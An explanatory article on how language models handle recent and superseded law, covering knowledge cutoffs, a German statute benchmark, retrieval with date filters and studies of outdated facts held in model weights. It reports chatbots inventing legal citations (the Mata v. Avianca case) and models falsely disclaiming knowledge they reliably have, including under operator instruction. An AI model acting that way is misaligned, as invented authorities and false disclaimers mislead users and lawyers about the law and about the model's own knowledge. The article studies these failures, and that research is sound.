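# How language models answer questions about recent law from memory, and why they wrongly claim not to know

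## What a language model can know about recent law

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A developer trains it by running an enormous collection of text through it and adjusting billions of numerical values, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights stay fixed after training ends, but legislatures continue to amend the law.

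A language model that answers from memory may state a notice period or a tax rate that has since changed. It may also invent an authority. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with precedents that a chatbot had made up. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) treats the case as the standard reference for this problem. A third possibility, which draws less attention, is that the model says it doesn't know the answer. This reply is often careful, but models also give it about rules they can state correctly.

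### Answering from the weights and answering from documents

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone, and a closed-book answer uses only that knowledge. In training, the model may have processed a statute along with news reports about it, law-firm newsletters, forum posts and old copies of the earlier text. All of them adjusted the same weights, so the model cannot look up the statute there as a separate document.

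A model may learn nothing usable from a document in its training data. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) checked this in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* using Pythia, a model whose training data is public. They searched that data for documents that answer a set of trivia questions. An earlier method classed a question as unanswerable for a model if the model failed to get it right every time. They found a supporting document in the training data for 94.7% of the questions this method would rule out. This figure is approximate because another language model judged which documents were relevant, and it agreed with human annotators about 83% of the time. Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can judge what a model knows only by its behaviour. Here, therefore, a model "knows" a rule if it can reliably give it or pick it out, whatever its training data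 contained.

With retrieval, a model can read a rule instead of having to remember it. A search component fetches documents from the web or a fixed collection and places their text before the question. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) describes what the whole system can know as a combination of the model's knowledge boundary and that of the retrieved material. In law, retrieval removes some errors and introduces others. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that systems without retrieval made up citations, while systems with it tend to cite real documents that are out of date or taken out of context. His argument is theoretical, and he did not compare systems. It is still plausible, because a search engine that ranks passages by similarity of meaning has little basis for ranking one version of a section above another when they differ in a single number.

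### Why a law has several dates

French law 2022-1348 is dated 24 October 2022. The official journal published it on 25 October, and it entered into force the next day, except for some changes that took effect on 1 January 2023. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) uses it as an example of how hard it is to keep a legal code current with software. For instance, one of the law's instructions replaces the second "and" in a numbered item of the Commercial Code with "or".

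Amending acts usually state only the changes and leave the reader to apply them to the older text. If the amending act was the only source on a change in a model's training data, the model has processed an instruction to swap a word, but not a sentence that states the new rule. That sentence would appear in a consolidated version of the code or in a commentary, and those tend to be published later.

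The gap between a law's adoption and its entry into force also affects what a model can know. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted a resolution on 12 June 2025 that cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, and the new units began operating on 1 July. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) built a test around this reform and point out that a model whose training data end between those two dates may know about the reform but not its details.

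A law can also end by express repeal, by expiring on a date written into it, by a court declaring it invalid, or tacitly, when a later law displaces it. Courts may still apply a law that has ended, because they generally judge events by the law that applied at the time, a principle called non-retroactivity. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) mentions exceptions for newer provisions that fill a gap in the earlier law or better protect the parties' rights.

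A law can also be in force without applying to every current event, or apply to events that predate it. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the examples of a tax statute that may be in force in October but apply only to taxable events from January, and a milder criminal law that may apply to acts committed before it. Transitional provisions add more dates. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes how South Korea changed its definition of small and medium-sized enterprises from the start of 2015, but an addendum let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018.

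The version in force is the text that governs on the date of the facts in question, and it may differ from the text in today's code. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions about time, has separate questions about when a given version took effect, which version was in force on a given day, and whether a given version was in force on that day.

### Three cutoff dates

"Knowledge cutoff" can refer to any of three dates, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

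The stated cutoff is the date that the developer publishes, though a developer can publish more than one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two in its *Models overview* for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model it has since superseded: August 2025 for the period in which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and January 2026 for the training data as a whole. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* instead gives August 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model's actual knowledge may run a few months past its stated cutoff.

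The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when asked when its training data ends. The model generates this date like any other answer, without consulting a record of its training, and the date can be badly wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a self-reported cutoff of September 2021 and a declared cutoff of July 2024. The paper's tests put the end of the model's reliable knowledge at September 2023.

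That last date is an effective cutoff, after which tests show that the model no longer answers dated questions on a subject reliably. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on dated financial facts. It takes a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as its normal level and sets a threshold halfway between that level and chance. The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. For a hypothetical model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly and would get 25% by guessing, the threshold is 52.5%. A different threshold would move the date somewhat.

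Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the idea of an effective cutoff in *Dated Data* (2024). They collected monthly snapshots of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and computed how well each model predicted each month's text. A model's effective cutoff for these pages is the month it predicts best. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were older than 2023.

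Web crawls from a recent year contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ only slightly, so models trained on these crawls can match older versions of a page better than recent ones. By contrast, models trained on the Pile, a collection whose makers deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, closely matched Wikipedia as it stood that month. Repetition evidently has a large effect. Cheng and colleagues did not test statutes, but if the same holds there, an old rule with twenty years of copies and commentary has an advantage over its replacement.

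One model can therefore also have a different effective cutoff for each subject, because the sources on different subjects stop at different points and repeat their content to different degrees. A national tax reform gets thousands of pages within a week, while a city ordinance gets perhaps a dozen in a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models on 18 recurring facts and found that the same model was current on some and behind on others. A model can also know some results of a single legal event and not others, which a single cutoff date doesn't describe well. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, four models could name the new province for 68 to 84% of the old communes whose province had been absorbed into another, but could give the new name of a renamed commune in at most 4% of cases.

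### Six replies to one question: an invented example

The country, the statute and the replies in this example are invented. Section 12 of Norland's Tenancies Act requires a landlord to give 30 days' notice. On 10 March 2025, parliament adopts an amendment that raises the period to 60 days. The gazette publishes it on 14 March, and it takes effect on 1 July 2025 for notices given on or after that day. A tenant asks a model without search: "My landlord gave me notice on 1 September 2025. I heard the rules changed that year. How many days does the law require?"

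| Kind of reply | What the model replies | What makes it that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Sixty days. Before July 2025 it was thirty." | It gives the version in force on 1 September 2025. |
| Stale answer | "Thirty days, under section 12 of the Tenancies Act." | Section 12 did require 30 days, but only until 30 June 2025. |
| Justified disclaimer | "That change may fall after my knowledge cutoff, so I don't know the current period." | The model cannot reliably give the new period or pick it out. |
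| False disclaimer | "That change may fall after my knowledge cutoff, so I don't know the current period." | The model reliably arrives at 60 days when it has to answer. |
| False denial | "Nothing changed in 2025. No such amendment exists." | The amendment exists, and the denial has no basis except that the model has no memory of it. |
| Fabricated citation | "Sixty days, under section 8 of the Tenant Notice Act 2025." | Norland has never had a Tenant Notice Act. |

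These kinds of error can overlap. "No such amendment exists, so it is thirty days" is both a false denial and a stale answer. The fabricated citation in the table comes with the right number, so the tenant would still learn the correct notice period, but a lawyer who copied the reference into a brief would be citing an invented source. A stale citation leads to a real provision in an old edition of the code, which is why some tests of legal citations count outdated and invented ones separately. Whether an answer is stale depends on the date of the facts. If the landlord had given notice on 15 June, thirty days would be correct and sixty wrong, even if the tenant asked in September.

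Both disclaimers are abstentions, meaning that the model declines to answer or says it does not know, and they are word for word the same, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text. The stated cutoff doesn't settle whether the disclaimer is justified either. It looks justified if the developer gives December 2024, but training may have included later text. With a stated cutoff of January 2026 it looks false, but Norland is a small country and its amendment may have left no usable trace in the weights.

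### Two measurements

It takes two measurements to distinguish a model that doesn't know about a recent law from one that wrongly claims not to know. One records whether the model says it knows, and the other records its answer when it has to choose.

Qian and colleagues take both on the same facts. For each of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy they first ask the model to select a value from a short list, usually of four, with no option to decline. In a separate prompt each value appears twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. If a model disclaims a group of facts and still selects the right values far more often than chance allows, its disclaimers about that group are largely false. If its choices on those facts are no better than chance, the disclaimers are justified. (GPT-5 showed a large gap of this kind.)

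A model could get 47% of the numerical facts right by repeating the previous month's value, so the authors exclude those facts when they score knowledge. They also weight interest-rate decisions so that always choosing "unchanged" scores no better than a blind guess. With these controls, the score expected by chance is about 0.27.

A test of Norland's law would need the same precautions. It would have to ask about provisions that had changed, because a model that knew only the old text could still answer questions about unchanged ones correctly. It would also need more than one question, because a model guessing among 30, 45, 60 and 90 days has a one in four chance of picking the correct answer, 60. With twenty amended provisions and four options each, guessing would give about five right answers on average, and the chance of getting fifteen or more would be roughly four in a million.

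The question's wording also matters, because the tenant's remark that the rules changed hints that 30 days is wrong. A fair test would give the date and leave out the remark. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, MiniMax-M3, a model below their threshold for knowing the Vietnamese reform, went from 0 to 43% correct when the question mentioned a reorganisation, but stayed in single digits when it gave only a date. They attributed the increase to guessing at plausible merger partners.

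Even in a careful test, a forced choice can reveal knowledge that an open question would not have brought out, because picking 60 days from a list is easier than producing it unaided. Qian and colleagues caution that free-form statements of knowledge may behave differently from multiple-choice ones. The evidence that a disclaimer is false is therefore strongest when the model also gives the right answer in its own words.

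### Errors about the law and errors about the model

A model can be wrong about Norland's law, as when it answers "thirty days", or about its own knowledge, as when it answers "I don't know" even though it reliably arrives at the correct answer, sixty. Either error can occur without the other. A model that answers "sixty days, but I'm only guessing", and gives sixty every time, is right about the law but wrong to call its answer a guess.

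Whether the second kind of error, a false disclaimer, is also dishonest depends on the definition of honesty, and researchers define it differently. Kusuma and colleagues divide honesty into self-knowledge, recognising the limits of what one knows, and self-expression, giving the correct answer when one has it. A false disclaimer fails at self-expression, whatever its cause. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to their justification, so a model can often be correct and still be dishonest. These definitions are useful for scoring behaviour, but they do not distinguish a mistake from a lie.

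Anthropic (2026) reports two separate tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5. One consists of factual questions on 41 subjects, answered without search and marked as right, wrong or declined. The other, a public test called MASK, measures whether the model will state something it believes is false when a user or an instruction presses it to. Only MASK tests for a conflict between what the model believes and what it asserts, and that conflict is also the better criterion for false disclaimers. Suppose the Norland model says it doesn't know the new notice period, rates its chance of being right as low whenever anyone asks, and then picks 60 days every time. The model has poor knowledge of its own abilities, but nothing suggests that it is hiding a better estimate of them.

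Honesty becomes an issue if the model rates its answer of 60 days as almost certain in one setting but claims to have no idea in another because an operator has told it to disclaim everything after 2024. That claim contradicts the model's own estimate. The operator may have good reasons for wanting no answers about recent law, and the model could respect them truthfully by saying, "I have instructions not to answer questions about recent law."

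## German statutes amended after the training cutoff

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 312 questions about German federal law whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. In 115 of them, the relevant provision changed after the study's cutoff date for training data, so a model working from memory is likely to give an outdated answer. The other 197 describe older events, and a model that applies today's text to them gets them wrong.

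### Building the questions

Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past statute texts, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website that publishes unofficial consolidated versions of federal laws with the date each took effect. They covered six statutes: the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code. They drew sections at random to avoid favoring textbook examples and landmark cases, which have probably appeared many times in training data.

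To make a post-cutoff question, the study's software picks a section with a version that took effect after the study's cutoff date, 1 November 2024, and pairs it with the previous version. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, then checks whether the change is substantive. A new deadline, amount or requirement counts, but an editorial correction does not. If the change passes, the same model writes a short case set after the cutoff, along with a reference answer. For questions about older events, the case is instead set when the earlier version was in force.

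The software produced 697 questions. A qualified lawyer and two senior law students reviewed them and kept 312. They dropped questions in which the amendment was only editorial, questions that bundled several issues together, and questions whose reference answer contained legal errors. They also dropped any question to which the old and new text gave the same result, so a model that correctly applies the wrong version should reach the wrong conclusion. Of the 312 questions, 39 overlap with another question about the same amendment and were kept to test whether scores stay stable when the story changes.

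### An objection by email

One question about law amended after the cutoff concerns a tenant, M, who receives a notice of termination on 10 February 2025. He can't find another home, and on 20 February he emails the landlord an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejects it because it isn't a letter signed by hand. The question is whether the objection is formally valid.

M's objection is valid because section 574b of the Civil Code lets a tenant object in "text form", which means a readable statement on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email qualifies. Until the end of 2024, the section required "written form", with a handwritten signature, and M's objection would have been invalid. The legal publisher Haufe's commentary on tenants' objections describes the change the same way. A model that has learned only the old section 574b will answer that M's objection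 is invalid.

The new rule took effect two months after the study's cutoff, but its wording was public well before the cutoff. Three official documents share the amending law's title, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act). The Bundesregierung's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the federal government's bill of 15 March 2024, replaces the word "schriftlich" (in writing) in section 574b with "in Textform" (in text form). The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024) records that parliament adopted the bill on 26 September. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024) is the Act as the federal law gazette published it on 29 October, three days before the cutoff, and it makes the same change to section 574b as the bill.

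A law can be in a model's training data before it takes effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* page gives a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.1, which Prior and colleagues call ChatGPT-5.1. That is four days after the Bundestag's vote and about a month before the gazette published the Act. The model could have learned the new wording from the bill or from commentary on it, but it had much less chance to learn that the wording had become law or when it would take effect. The bill's transitional rules still had placeholders for the dates. Even in the published Act, the general commencement clause gives only a formula, the first day of the quarter after publication, which was 1 January 2025.

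The bill may also have had little effect on the model's weights. The change to section 574b is one swapped word in a 35-page Act with 74 articles, many of which make the same swap in other laws. But the bill's introduction lists looser form requirements in civil law among its four main measures. A model that had learned the general direction of the reform could have guessed that M's email was good enough, even if it had learned nothing about section 574b.

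This probably affects more than one question. The software selects provisions by the date they took effect, not the date they were published, and the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act amended four of the six statutes in the benchmark. Prior and colleagues don't report how many of the 115 questions rest on texts that were public before 1 November 2024. An outdated answer to one of these questions could come from a model that was never trained on the amendment, or from one that was but still gives the older rule.

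### Answers with and without documents

Prior and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the post-cutoff questions, assuming that both models' training data ends before 1 November 2024. They excluded DeepSeek from this part because they found no reliable public source for its cutoff.

Each model answered in four settings, the first of them closed-book. With web search, it decided for itself whether to search and wrote its own queries. The remaining two settings used retrieval with a date filter, which works as follows:

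1. A text pattern extracts the date from the question, and the model names the statute that applies.
2. The system discards every version of a section that was not in force on that date.
3. In one variant, the system converts the question and the remaining passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the six passages closest to the question. In the other variant, the model reads the statute's table of contents and selects sections itself.
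4. The model receives the full text of the selected sections and answers.

For M's email, the filter removes the old section 574b before the search begins, so the model can't find the handwritten-signature rule among its documents.

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether it reaches the right conclusion (outcome), gives a correct derivation (reasoning), identifies the necessary provisions (legal basis), and applies the right version of them (version). The table shows the percentage of the 115 answers with a perfect score on each criterion, and the number of refusals.

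| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, closed-book | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and similarity | 83% | 50% | 47% | 75% | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 46% | 48% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, closed-book | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
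| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and similarity | 87% | 51% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 50% | 48% | 71% | 2 |

The zeros for reasoning exaggerate how badly the models did because they count only perfect scores, which both models reached only about half the time even when given the right texts. Without documents, the average scores for reasoning and version were still very low, at around 0.2 for ChatGPT-5.1 and 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

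The 40% score for outcome, by contrast, overstates ChatGPT-5.1's knowledge. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, as M's does, and a guess is right half the time. A model can also answer yes for a bad reason, and an answer that ignores section 574b and treats an email as enough for any notice still gets full marks for outcome. At least 30 of ChatGPT-5.1's 46 correct conclusions came in answers without a perfect score for version. Luck helps much less when the answer is a number. The same Act cut the period for which firms must keep accounting vouchers from ten years to eight, and a model that has to supply the figure will rarely guess eight.

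If all 115 questions were yes-or-no, a score of 40% would be worse than chance, and guessing would produce a score that low only about one time in fifty. How the reviewers selected the questions would explain this, since a model that consistently applies the old law should get nearly all of them wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, because chance is lower on questions with more than two possible answers, but it fits the paper's interpretation that the models mostly applied superseded provisions with confidence.

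Web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on outcome from 24 to 63%, but ChatGPT-5.1's only from 40 to 47%. Each model chose whether to search, so the difference could come from how often they searched or from what they found, and the published results don't separate the two. Date-filtered retrieval beat both the closed-book setting and web search on all four criteria, by statistically significant margins for both models. It made no significant difference whether the system picked sections by similarity or the model picked them from the table of contents. Removing the date filter for a subset of the questions lowered accuracy substantially, though the paper gives no figures. The filter therefore seems to matter more than how the sections are picked.

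Finding the right date was also easier than it would be in practice, because every case was written to include a suitable one. M's question contains two dates, the notice on 10 February and the objection on 20 February, and either one leads to the right text. If the notice had arrived on 20 December 2024 and M had objected on 5 January 2025, a pattern that picked the first date in the question would retrieve the handwritten-signature rule instead of the correct one. By the reasoning of the reference answer, the date of the objection decides which rule applies, and the Act's transitional rules for leases cover only commercial and farm leases. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* treats finding the legally decisive event as part of the legal reasoning, and a text pattern can't determine which event is decisive.

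A language model graded the answers, so Prior and colleagues had a legal expert independently grade 192 answers to 48 of the questions. They measured agreement between the two with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.75 overall, 0.86 for outcome and 0.55 for legal basis. It was lower for closed-book and web answers (0.59 to 0.64) than for answers with date-filtered retrieval (0.73 to 0.81). The small closed-book percentages for reasoning and legal basis are therefore rough, but grading errors on this scale could not produce the gap between 40% and 83% on outcome.

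### Cases under an older version

In another question, set on 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample. A judge is on duty, but the officer deliberately doesn't ask for a judicial order. The Code of Criminal Procedure has allowed the police to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases only since 24 August 2017, so the officer acted unlawfully. A model that applies the current text will answer that the officer acted lawfully.

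The 84 questions that combine several provisions work the same way. In one, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses 1.2 million euros. The Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros then, and has since raised the cap to 1.5 million for companies of this kind. A model has to find the basis for the claim, the auditor's duties and the cap, and then use the old figure for the cap even if the other provisions are still current. (Too few provisions had changed since November 2024 to build a post-cutoff set like this.)

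Prior and colleagues gave these questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the leading models at the time. DeepSeek had no built-in search tool, so in the web setting a script ran the search and passed it the results. The table shows the percentage of perfect outcome scores, first for questions on a single provision and then for questions on several.

| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Date filter and similarity | Date filter and table of contents |
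|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% / 43% | 47% / 39% | 73% / 57% | 73% / 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 26% | 64% / 64% | 79% / 74% | 81% / 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% / 27% | 40% / 30% | 50% / 39% | 44% / 45% |

The events in these cases took place between 2005 and June 2024, and most of the relevant texts had been public for years. Without documents, the models still did about as badly as the other two had done on new law. Outdated knowledge can't explain these errors, because the older rule is the correct one here. The models either didn't have that rule in usable form or didn't recognise from the date that it applied.

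Retrieval helped DeepSeek much less than it helped ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so having the right version of a statute doesn't guarantee a right answer. Much of ChatGPT-5.2's apparent shortfall against Claude Opus 4.5 on single provisions comes from refusals. With the table of contents, ChatGPT-5.2 refused 15 of 113 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 refused one. Assuming refusals earned no credit, ChatGPT-5.2 was right on 84% of the questions it answered and Claude Opus 4.5 on 82%.

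Nearly every combination of model and setting had a lower average score on questions about several provisions, but the drop was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5.2 with similarity search (0.73 to 0.60, p = 0.048). With twelve comparisons, one result just under the 0.05 threshold could easily be chance.

Prior and colleagues also split the cases at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of their date range. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the more recent cases than on the older ones. In the other setups, the difference was only about 0.04 to 0.06 and not significant. Prior and colleagues conclude that the preference for newer law comes mainly from web search, which tends to return the current version of a statute even for a question about a past one. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. A provision that lapsed in 2008 may have left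 fewer pages online than one that lapsed in 2020, so even a search engine that ignored the age of pages could do worse on the older case. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias mixed and don't claim to have found a robust bias in the models.

### What the refusals measure

In the closed-book setting, Prior and colleagues instructed each model to act as a German legal expert and to answer only from the legal texts provided, but they provided none. If the information was insufficient, the model was to reply with the sentence "The information provided is not sufficient to answer the question." A model that followed these instructions literally would have refused all 115 post-cutoff questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of them and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none.

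ChatGPT-5.1 answered every question, even though its prompt gave it a ready-made way to decline and favoured using it. Only 16 of its answers got a perfect score for version. If the model had a strong tendency to decline questions about recent law, this prompt should have brought it out. Prior and colleagues also infer from the small number of refusals that the models rarely signalled uncertainty. But the refusals they describe are one-line replies, so a count of them would miss answers that apply the old rule and warn that the law may have changed since.

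Claude Sonnet 3.7's 22 refusals are harder to interpret because the fixed sentence is about the information provided, not the model's knowledge or cutoff. The model may have declined because it was unsure of the law or noticed the texts were missing. The older cases suggest that recent law was not the only trigger. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 closed-book questions on single provisions, a slightly higher rate, although every event in them dated from mid-2024 or earlier. ChatGPT-5.2 refused only one of those questions without documents but 11 to 15 with date-filtered documents, as one would expect if it used the sentence to report that the retrieved sections didn't cover the case.

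The counts also can't show whether a refusal was a false disclaimer, because Prior and colleagues did not require Claude Sonnet 3.7 to answer the 22 questions it refused. Most of the refusals were probably justified, whatever caused them, since the model did poorly on the 93 questions it attempted. If the refusals earned no credit, it was right on about 30% of those 93, and it got a perfect score for version on six.

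A test of spontaneous disclaimers would need a prompt without the instruction to rely on provided texts or a ready-made refusal. The test would count how often the model mentions its cutoff unasked, including when it goes on to answer the question.

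## Outdated rules preferred to newer ones the model has learned

The German questions couldn't show whether a model that gave an old rule had also learned the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a simpler kind of fact, who holds an office. They found that small open models sometimes rank a former office-holder above the successor, but reverse the ranking when the question includes a date.

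### Two conditions and a filter

Hossain and colleagues call this parametric temporal conflict. Take a question q, an answer that used to be correct (old), the answer that replaced it (new), and a cue c that adds a date to the question. A model is in conflict over q if it meets two conditions:

- P(old | q) > P(new | q)
- P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

Here P(old | q) is the probability the model assigns to the old answer after reading the question. The conditions require the model to rank the old answer first when the question has no date and to rank the new answer well ahead when it has one, though in the count any lead for the new answer is enough. A model in conflict over Norland's Tenancies Act would favour 30 days for "How much notice must a landlord give?" and 60 days for the same question "as of September 2025".

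A reversal alone doesn't show that the model knows the new answer, since one name will rank above the other even when both are implausible. Hossain and colleagues therefore keep a record for a given model only if the new name has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a short fragment of text), or about 5%, under the dated question. Below that, they class the knowledge as missing.

This threshold is low. A four-token name passes with a total probability of about six in a million (e⁻¹²). The name can reach the required average if its later tokens are easy to predict from the first, so a model may pass the filter even if it is unlikely to produce the name.

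### 8,746 changes of office-holder

The records come from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each record pairs two consecutive holders of a post, with a handover between 2010 and 2024. Software checked that the first holder had served at least 180 days and that the end of the first term and the start of the second were no more than 60 days apart. Hossain and colleagues have released a sample of 200 records for manual checking but report no results from it yet.

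For each record, they compared the model's scores for the two names after "Who is the [role] of [subject]?" and after "As of [date], who was the [role] of [subject]?", where the date fell in the successor's term. They used four base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chat assistant. The first two rows of the table show how many records passed the filter and how many of those were in conflict. The remaining rows show how often each intervention made the new name score higher than the old one in the conflict cases.

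| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that passed the filter | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| In conflict, of those that passed | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Date placed before the question | 61% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Instruction to give the current fact | 42% | 28% | 15% | 19% |
| Activations copied at the best layer | 72% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
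| Edit along one direction | 52% | 62% | 29% | 38% |
| Edit along a random direction | 26% | 18% | 24% | 31% |

Conflict is a small part of the problem in these models. Without a date, they ranked the old name first in 53 to 54% of all records, but only 2.4 to 7.3% of all records met both conditions before filtering. In most of the other records where the old name ranked first without a date, it still ranked first when a date was added, so the test provides no evidence that the models had usable knowledge of the successor.

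The published rates also imply that the date moved the ranking the wrong way in some records. For Llama 3.1 8B, it moved the new name ahead in 7.3% of all records and behind in about 2.8%. For the smaller Qwen model, the figures are 2.4% and about 1.9%. Some of the reversals counted as conflict are therefore probably noise between two names with nearly equal scores, and in the smallest model most of them could be.

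### What a date recovers

Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date recovers the newer fact in 61 to 81% of conflict cases. They had selected these cases because one dated wording, "As of [date]", already put the new name ahead. They then tried a second wording, with "In [date]:" in front of the plain question. The result therefore shows that the two wordings usually have the same effect, not that a date would correct 61 to 81% of a model's outdated answers.

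The instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked far less often, in 15 to 42% of cases. One reason may be that the "new" answer isn't always current. The benchmark includes France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, but Emmanuel Macron has been president since 2017. Neither of the benchmark's names correctly answers "Who is the head of state of France?", so an instruction to be current gives the model no reason to put Hollande first.

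All these rates measure which of two names the models ranked higher. When the models wrote their own answers to a held-out set of conflict cases, they gave the new name in only 1 to 15% of them, even with the date prefix. Many of the other replies were definitions, for example that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. Base models often continue a question without answering it, so these results don't refute the effect, but it's unclear how often a user would see the correction.

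*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives better evidence that one model can hold both an old fact and its replacement. The researchers kept only cases in which a model correctly answered the same question for at least two years with different answers, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 and in 2020. All four open models they tested, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, had enough of these cases to study. The prompts started with five worked examples, which show a base model what kind of reply to give. But every question included a year, so the experiment doesn't show which answer the models give when no year is specified.

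### Copying activations from one prompt to another

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 of them in the models Hossain and colleagues tested. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer updates. Activation patching tests which of these numbers affect the answer:

1. Run the model on the dated question and save the last token's activations at one layer.
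2. Run the model on the undated question up to the same layer.
3. Replace the last token's activations there with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the scores of the two names.
5. Repeat this for every conflict case and every layer.

If the new name now ranks first, the copied numbers carried enough of the date's effect to reverse the ranking without a date in the question. At the most effective layer, the ranking reversed in 72 to 85% of cases. Patches in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect.

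The layer at which patches start to work is more informative than the high peaks, because it shows how deep in the model the date's effect reaches the end of the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching is most effective at the last layer, where the model computes its next token directly from the last token's activations, so copying those activations is close to copying the dated answer.

Niwa and colleagues traced the earlier steps by blocking the connections that carry information about the year to other tokens. The year affects the answer by two routes. Information about it reaches the tokens of the subject, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo", in the early to middle layers, and reaches the prompt's last token directly from the middle layers on. They also copied the activations of the subject's last token from one question into another that differed only in the year. This raised the score of the answer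 for the copied year, lowered the score of the answer for the replaced year, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. The year therefore seems to select among several stored answers rather than generally favour newer ones.

Hossain and colleagues also tried to reproduce the date's effect without running each question with a date. They averaged the difference between dated and undated activations over conflict cases and added a multiple of this average to the activations of undated questions. This put the new name first in 29 to 62% of cases, compared with 18 to 31% when they added a random vector of the same length. The gap is large for both Qwen models but only five points for Mistral and seven for Llama. The random vector also reversed many rankings, which is another sign that many of them were close.

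The edit has little practical use, because it also changed 15 to 22% of the rankings in held-out records without a conflict. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise conflict from a model's activations, so that the edit could be applied only where needed, but the classifier failed. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random conflict case above a random other case, was between 0.47 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. At the main threshold it caught 3 to 23% of the conflicts. A list of facts known to cause conflicts wouldn't solve this either, because those facts differ from model to model. At least one of the four models had a conflict on 1,287 records, but all four had one on only six of these.

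### The audit of Indian contract law

The same effect may occur in law. Specific performance is a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages for breaking it. Indian courts used to have discretion over whether to grant it, but the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act 2018 made it the default remedy, with exceptions. The Act predates every current model's training cutoff by several years.

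In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave 60 short scenarios to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity, and Meta AI in WhatsApp (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). On the ten scenarios about the 2018 amendments and related developments, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. On twenty about older doctrine (offer and acceptance, capacity and consent), the systems got 80 to 100% right.

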